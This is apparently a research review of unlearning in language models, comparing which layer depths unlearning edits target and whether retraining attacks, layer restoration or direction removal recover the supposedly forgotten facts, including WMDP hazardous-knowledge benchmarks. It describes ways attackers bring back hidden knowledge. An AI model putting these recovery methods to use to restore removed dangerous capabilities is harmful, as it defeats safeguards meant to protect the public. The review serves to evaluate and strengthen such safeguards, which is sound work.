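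The crossed experiment would be a modest extension of existing work. LACUNA's program can already restrict learning to any set of weights, so researchers could confine each set to a band of layers. They would first need to check that the model learns the facts equally well at every depth. Facts planted near the output might also force the model to recall them in an unusual way, because few layers remain to copy an answer from the subject to the end of the prompt. In that case, even a clear result might not apply to facts learned in a model's original training.

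## Attempts to recover the knowledge after editing at different depths

Deeb and Roger ran a test close to one of the 12 combinations in that design. They taught a model new facts by training the lower half of its layers, made it unlearn them by training the upper half, and then recovered most of them by retraining. Editing only the layers above those that store the facts can therefore hide the facts without removing them.

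It is not clear that editing at the right depth removes the knowledge. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found that edits to early feed-forward networks withstood retraining better than edits to components chosen by causal tracing, but edits to the whole model withstood it almost as well.

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) ran three unlearning methods at five depths, then retrained each resulting model to try to recover the knowledge. The choice of method mattered more than the depth. The other studies in this section give only indirect evidence about depth, because they vary the training loss, the kind of weight or the way of restoring the model.

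### Restoring an unlearned model piece by piece

In 2024, Hong and colleagues asked which parts of a model carry the effect of ordinary unlearning. They made Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B forget ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter and Star Wars, using DPO and gradient difference. Both methods compute the loss at the output, and the researchers apparently left every layer free to change. They then copied one of three things from the original model back into the unlearned one, five adjacent layers at a time:

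- the value vectors of the feed-forward networks, which are weights
- the coefficients that set how strongly each value vector contributes
- the outputs of attention

To measure recovery, they compared each model's token scores with the original model's over the next 30 tokens:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the restored model}}{\text{error of the unlearned model}}$$

A score of 1 means the restored model matches the original, and 0 means the restoration didn't help. Restoring value vectors gave scores below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more. Attention outputs seemed to matter too, but when the researchers kept the later coefficients in their unlearned state, restoring attention outputs alone gave scores of only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo.

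Hong and colleagues concluded that these methods leave the stored knowledge intact and change how the model retrieves it, mainly through the last feed-forward networks. They also found that answers to unrelated questions drifted from their original wording as unlearning progressed.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems about which layers training changed. The model computes each coefficient from a hidden state that depends on all the earlier layers. If training had changed only layer 10, the coefficients in layers 30 to 32 would also differ, and copying back the original ones would still restore much of the answer. The score of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that training changed the last layers' weights. The near-zero score for value vectors is also ambiguous, because a value vector with a coefficient near zero adds almost nothing, whether or not training has altered it. Comparing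 the weights in each layer directly would have been more informative, but Hong and colleagues report this comparison only for the unembedding matrix and the normalization layers, which barely changed.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem by swapping whole layers, including their weights. In a model unlearned with RMU, restoring the original layer 6, 7 or 8 raised WMDP accuracy to 63%, 62% or 47%, respectively. Inserting any one of the unlearned layers into the original model left accuracy at 64% to 66%, and accuracy fell to 30% only when all three were inserted. The edits worked only in combination, and the rest of the model could still use the knowledge once one edit was removed.

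An attacker normally doesn't have the original model, but the researchers could still recover part of the lost accuracy without it. They calculated one direction from the unlearned model alone and removed it from the hidden states. How much they recovered depended on the unlearning method.

Restoration can also overstate how much knowledge a method has hidden rather than removed, so a high score after restoration is not enough to show that unlearning failed. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that some classifiers with 0% forget accuracy were fully restorable, but a reference model retrained without the forget set also reached high accuracy after restoration. The paper attributes this to knowledge from pretraining.

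### Why the retraining test needs independent facts

Deeb and Roger's retraining test needs only the unlearned weights and the facts in T, not any parts from the original model. It works only if training on T doesn't teach the model V, the facts that the attacker tries to recover. If two questions concern the same property of a virus, training on one can teach the answer to the other, and accuracy will rise even in a model that had lost both. Researchers who use overlapping questions have to keep the attack small to limit this leakage, so they may miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger used independent facts, so they could train on hundreds of examples.

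Gentle unlearning does not fully explain the recovery of at least 88% for facts from the original training. On the Years dataset, the researchers made RMU so strong that retain accuracy fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material. They also attacked a model trained to resist fine-tuning. After a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, they reached about the same accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model.

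Multiple-choice accuracy may overstate how usable the recovered knowledge is. In a separate set of tests, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that only 40% to 47% of recovered WMDP answers seemed genuine, while the rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. Still, a model that picks the right letter far more often than chance must have kept some information about the answer.

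### Facts in the lower half, edits in the upper half

These main experiments did not vary depth. Deeb and Roger controlled it in a separate stress test, which used the invented names and birth years of Random Birthdays:

1. They froze the upper half of the layers and trained the lower half until the model answered 98% of the questions correctly.
2. They then froze the lower half and applied gradient difference to the upper half, with the loss at the output. The retain set consisted of other invented people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays and not birthdays in general.
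3. They ran the retraining test.

Unlearning lowered forget accuracy to 35% and left retain accuracy at 82%. Retraining quickly raised forget accuracy to 83%. Unlearning had not changed the weights in the lower half of the model, so the facts they held remained.

In the main experiments, Deeb and Roger did not confine the facts or the edits to half of the model, and the recovery rate on Random Birthdays after gradient difference was below 35%. The contrast with the stress test suggests that an edit lasts only if it reaches the storage layers. But the two experiments also used different retain sets, and Deeb and Roger did not try unlearning in the lower half. The stress test therefore shows that a broad form of head selection can leave facts recoverable, but not that bottom selection would have removed them.

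Deeb and Roger expect that the retraining test might also miss hidden facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model, such as a different layer, because restoring the facts in T would then not restore those in V. This matters for any method that works through the model in pieces, including KUnBR. KUnBR's low accuracy after retraining could be partly due to hiding facts in more scattered places.

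### Looking up a fact and carrying it to the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues chose which layers to edit based on what each layer does. Like Meng and colleagues, they distinguished looking up a fact from carrying it to the output. Early feed-forward networks add attributes such as "basketball" to the hidden state at an athlete's name, and later attention heads and feed-forward networks extract the relevant attribute and turn it into an answer. An edit to the extraction stage could leave "basketball" in the hidden state, where a differently worded question might still retrieve it.

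To find the lookup stage for sports facts, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer. They selected the feed-forward networks in the layers where accuracy rose steeply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

CounterFact, a set of more varied facts, has too many possible answers for such classifiers. For this dataset, the researchers first identified the components that directly affect the token scores, then selected the feed-forward networks that influence the answer through those components.

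They compared these choices with those of causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients. Both are "output tracing" methods, which rate a component by its effect on the final answer. Attribution patching tended to select later feed-forward networks in all three models, while causal tracing also selected some of the early lookup networks, especially in Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers edited 16 CounterFact facts, causal tracing's selection included 36% of the lookup weights.

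Most of the experiments replaced facts instead of erasing them. The model was trained to give a false answer, such as the wrong sport for an athlete, while preserving other facts and its performance on general text. The loss was computed at the output, and training could change only the selected components.

### Reworded questions and side effects

All the main selections worked well on the prompts used in training, so the researchers also asked about the same facts in multiple-choice form. After edits to 16 or 64 athletes, models with edited lookup layers chose the new answer more often than the other models did, by over 40 percentage points. When the task was to change every player of one sport to golf, the selections performed about equally. On CounterFact, the lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions and changed slightly fewer similar facts by mistake.

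One experiment, closer to ordinary unlearning, lowered the probability of the correct sport for all basketball players without training the model to give a replacement answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Updated components | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup feed-forward networks | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
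| Causal tracing's choice | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching's choice | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward networks | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

When attribution patching chose what to edit, forgetting looked perfect on the training prompt, but the model still answered most of the questions correctly in multiple-choice form. Editing either the lookup layers or the whole model prevented this. The whole-model edit scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, so the lookup edit's even lower score is not clearly better. The lookup edit had a small advantage in utility, scoring 1.8 points higher on MMLU.

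### Retraining after lookup edits

Guo, Syed and colleagues tested recovery using Deeb and Roger's design. They retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Accuracy rose to as much as 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing, but only to about 20% after lookup edits.

Results in an appendix show that editing the whole model, all feed-forward networks, random components or random feed-forward networks was "competitive" with editing the lookup layers. The experiment therefore gives good reason to avoid the components that causal tracing picked, but little reason to prefer the lookup layers to these alternatives.

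The test was also small, covering only 8 or 32 athletes (half of the 16 or 64), so a few answers could shift a model's score considerably. A score of 20% is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, so the models were probably still giving the false answers from their training. This doesn't prove that they had lost the true ones.

The other tasks did not distinguish between the layer selections. On CounterFact, no edited model regained more than 7% accuracy. After the edit that changed every player of one sport to golf, all models regained 100%, because the sport of half the players can be inferred from that of the other half. Independent facts are meant to prevent this leakage.

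Classifiers trained on the hidden states also supported the lookup account. After edits chosen by causal tracing, they could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from early layers. Lookup edits reduced their accuracy the most. Part of the difference is automatic, since changing a late layer cannot alter the hidden states below it. In Gemma 2 9B, editing the whole model again did about as well as editing the lookup layers.

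The researchers also restricted both output tracing methods to feed-forward networks and had them select as many as the lookup method did. This is the study's most direct comparison of depths, although causal tracing's choices partly overlapped with the lookup layers. When causal tracing selected only feed-forward networks, retraining again recovered much of the forgotten material, so causal tracing's poor result was not just due to editing attention. But editing random feed-forward networks held up about as well after retraining as editing the lookup layers, except on multiple-choice questions, where it did worse.

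### Later challenges

No direct replication seems to have moved the same edit between lookup layers and later layers and then retrained on independent facts. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) questions how far the approach extends. It argues that such methods succeed in unlearning because the usual tasks involve facts, which depend mainly on feed-forward networks. For skills that rely on attention, it found no comparable advantage over random selection. It also argues that a map of a model's components goes out of date as training changes the model.

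*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a memorized secret came back within one to three training steps, whether the edit had changed attention's value matrix, a feed-forward network, both, or the embedding. But the attacker trained on the secret itself, which is much easier than recovering V from T. The experiment also compared kinds of weights rather than depths.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that late changes are not always superficial. Its method for reducing toxic language applies a loss to the last layer's hidden states, and it changed the weights most from the middle to the final layers. The effect survived relearning better than that of DPO or NPO. However, the method also changed the weights much more than they did, so the size of the change could explain the difference.

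In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) linked a model's resistance to recovery with the distance between its original and unlearned weights. In their image classifiers, accuracy on forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after training on the retain set alone. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that distance can mislead, because a large change may mostly damage weights that the retain set needs, while a small one may resist recovery if it changes the weights that matter for the forget set.

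### The case for selective updates

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* (2025) attributes easy recovery to unlearning too much. There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". The model could forget the fact, or it could lose its understanding of the word "capital". In the paper's experiments, unlearning France's capital also unlearned Italy's about 75% as strongly. If unlearning a dangerous fact similarly disrupts the model's general knowledge of biology, an attacker can repair that knowledge by training on other biology texts, which also brings back the dangerous fact.

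Sondej and Yang give a similar figure of 84% for Spain, but they calculate it from the similarity between the weight updates for the two facts, not from a loss of accuracy. In further examples, the overlap was only about 8% to 10% for facts such as the chemical composition of salt.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first remedy, Disruption Masking, in full. The method compares each weight's unlearning gradient with its gradient on the retain set and sets the update to zero if their signs differ, as with 0.3 and −0.1. A weight therefore moves only if the same small step would also help on the retain set. Combined with two other techniques, this beat the previous best method by 40%. Sondej and colleagues found it best to train the first matrix of each feed-forward network, but they didn't compare depths.

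The attack also did not use independent facts. In a comment under the progress report, a co-author of the retraining test called the WMDP results surprisingly weak. The respondent agreed that the drop in accuracy was underwhelming and blamed it mainly on the method still not being selective enough.

### Selectivity and depth in one experiment

Sondej and Yang's later method, CIR, filters the update before it reaches the weights. For one token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activation coming in and the gradient coming back. Both consist mostly of patterns that many texts share. CIR finds the average activation and the main directions p_i in which activations vary, and removes them:

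$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

Here a′ is the activation with the average direction removed. CIR does the same to the gradients, so the remaining update is more specific to the forget set.

In 50 unlearning runs with various settings, Sondej and Yang found that forgetting survived retraining if it happened before the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, while later forgetting was usually reversible. They suggest this explains Deeb and Roger's results, since the models in that study could lose up to 5% of their retain accuracy. But they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it needs testing on other models and data.

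Their search for the best layers is the most useful evidence on depth. They used Llama 3.1 8B and stopped each run once general performance worsened by 0.5%. Circuit breaking turns hidden states on forget examples away from their original direction. MLP breaking does something similar to the outputs of the feed-forward networks. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after retraining, so lower is better.

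| Layers targeted | Circuit breaking | CIR with circuit breaking | CIR with MLP breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 55.2 | 51.0 | 47.4 |
| 6–12 | 57.2 | 43.7 | 37.4 |
| 12–18 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 44.5 |
| 18–24 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 48.2 |
| 24–30 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 41.0 |

CIR with MLP breaking did better at its worst depth than plain circuit breaking did at its best. But depth still mattered with CIR's selective updates. Layers 6 to 12 gave the best result for both losses, 9 to 11 points better than the worst depth. Plain circuit breaking varied by only 2 points across depths, probably because it could remove very little at any depth before it reached the 0.5% limit.

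The last row is hard to reconcile with the view that edits near the output can only suppress knowledge. With MLP breaking, layers 24 to 30 came second, less than 4 points behind layers 6 to 12. The difference may be noise, because the test probably used no more than about 40 questions and the table gives no spread between runs. Sondej and Yang also don't make clear whether layers below the targeted range could change. If they could, the last row would show the effect of applying the loss at late layers, not of editing only those layers.

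*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives evidence from separate retraining tests that selectivity helps. In three settings, adding CIR to MLP breaking lowered accuracy after retraining from 55.8% to 37.2%, from 58.8% to 29.7% and from 51.5% to 39.4%, while MMLU accuracy was 3 to 6 points higher. Retraining still raised forget accuracy by 7 to 17 points in the CIR models, so some of the knowledge had survived in them too.
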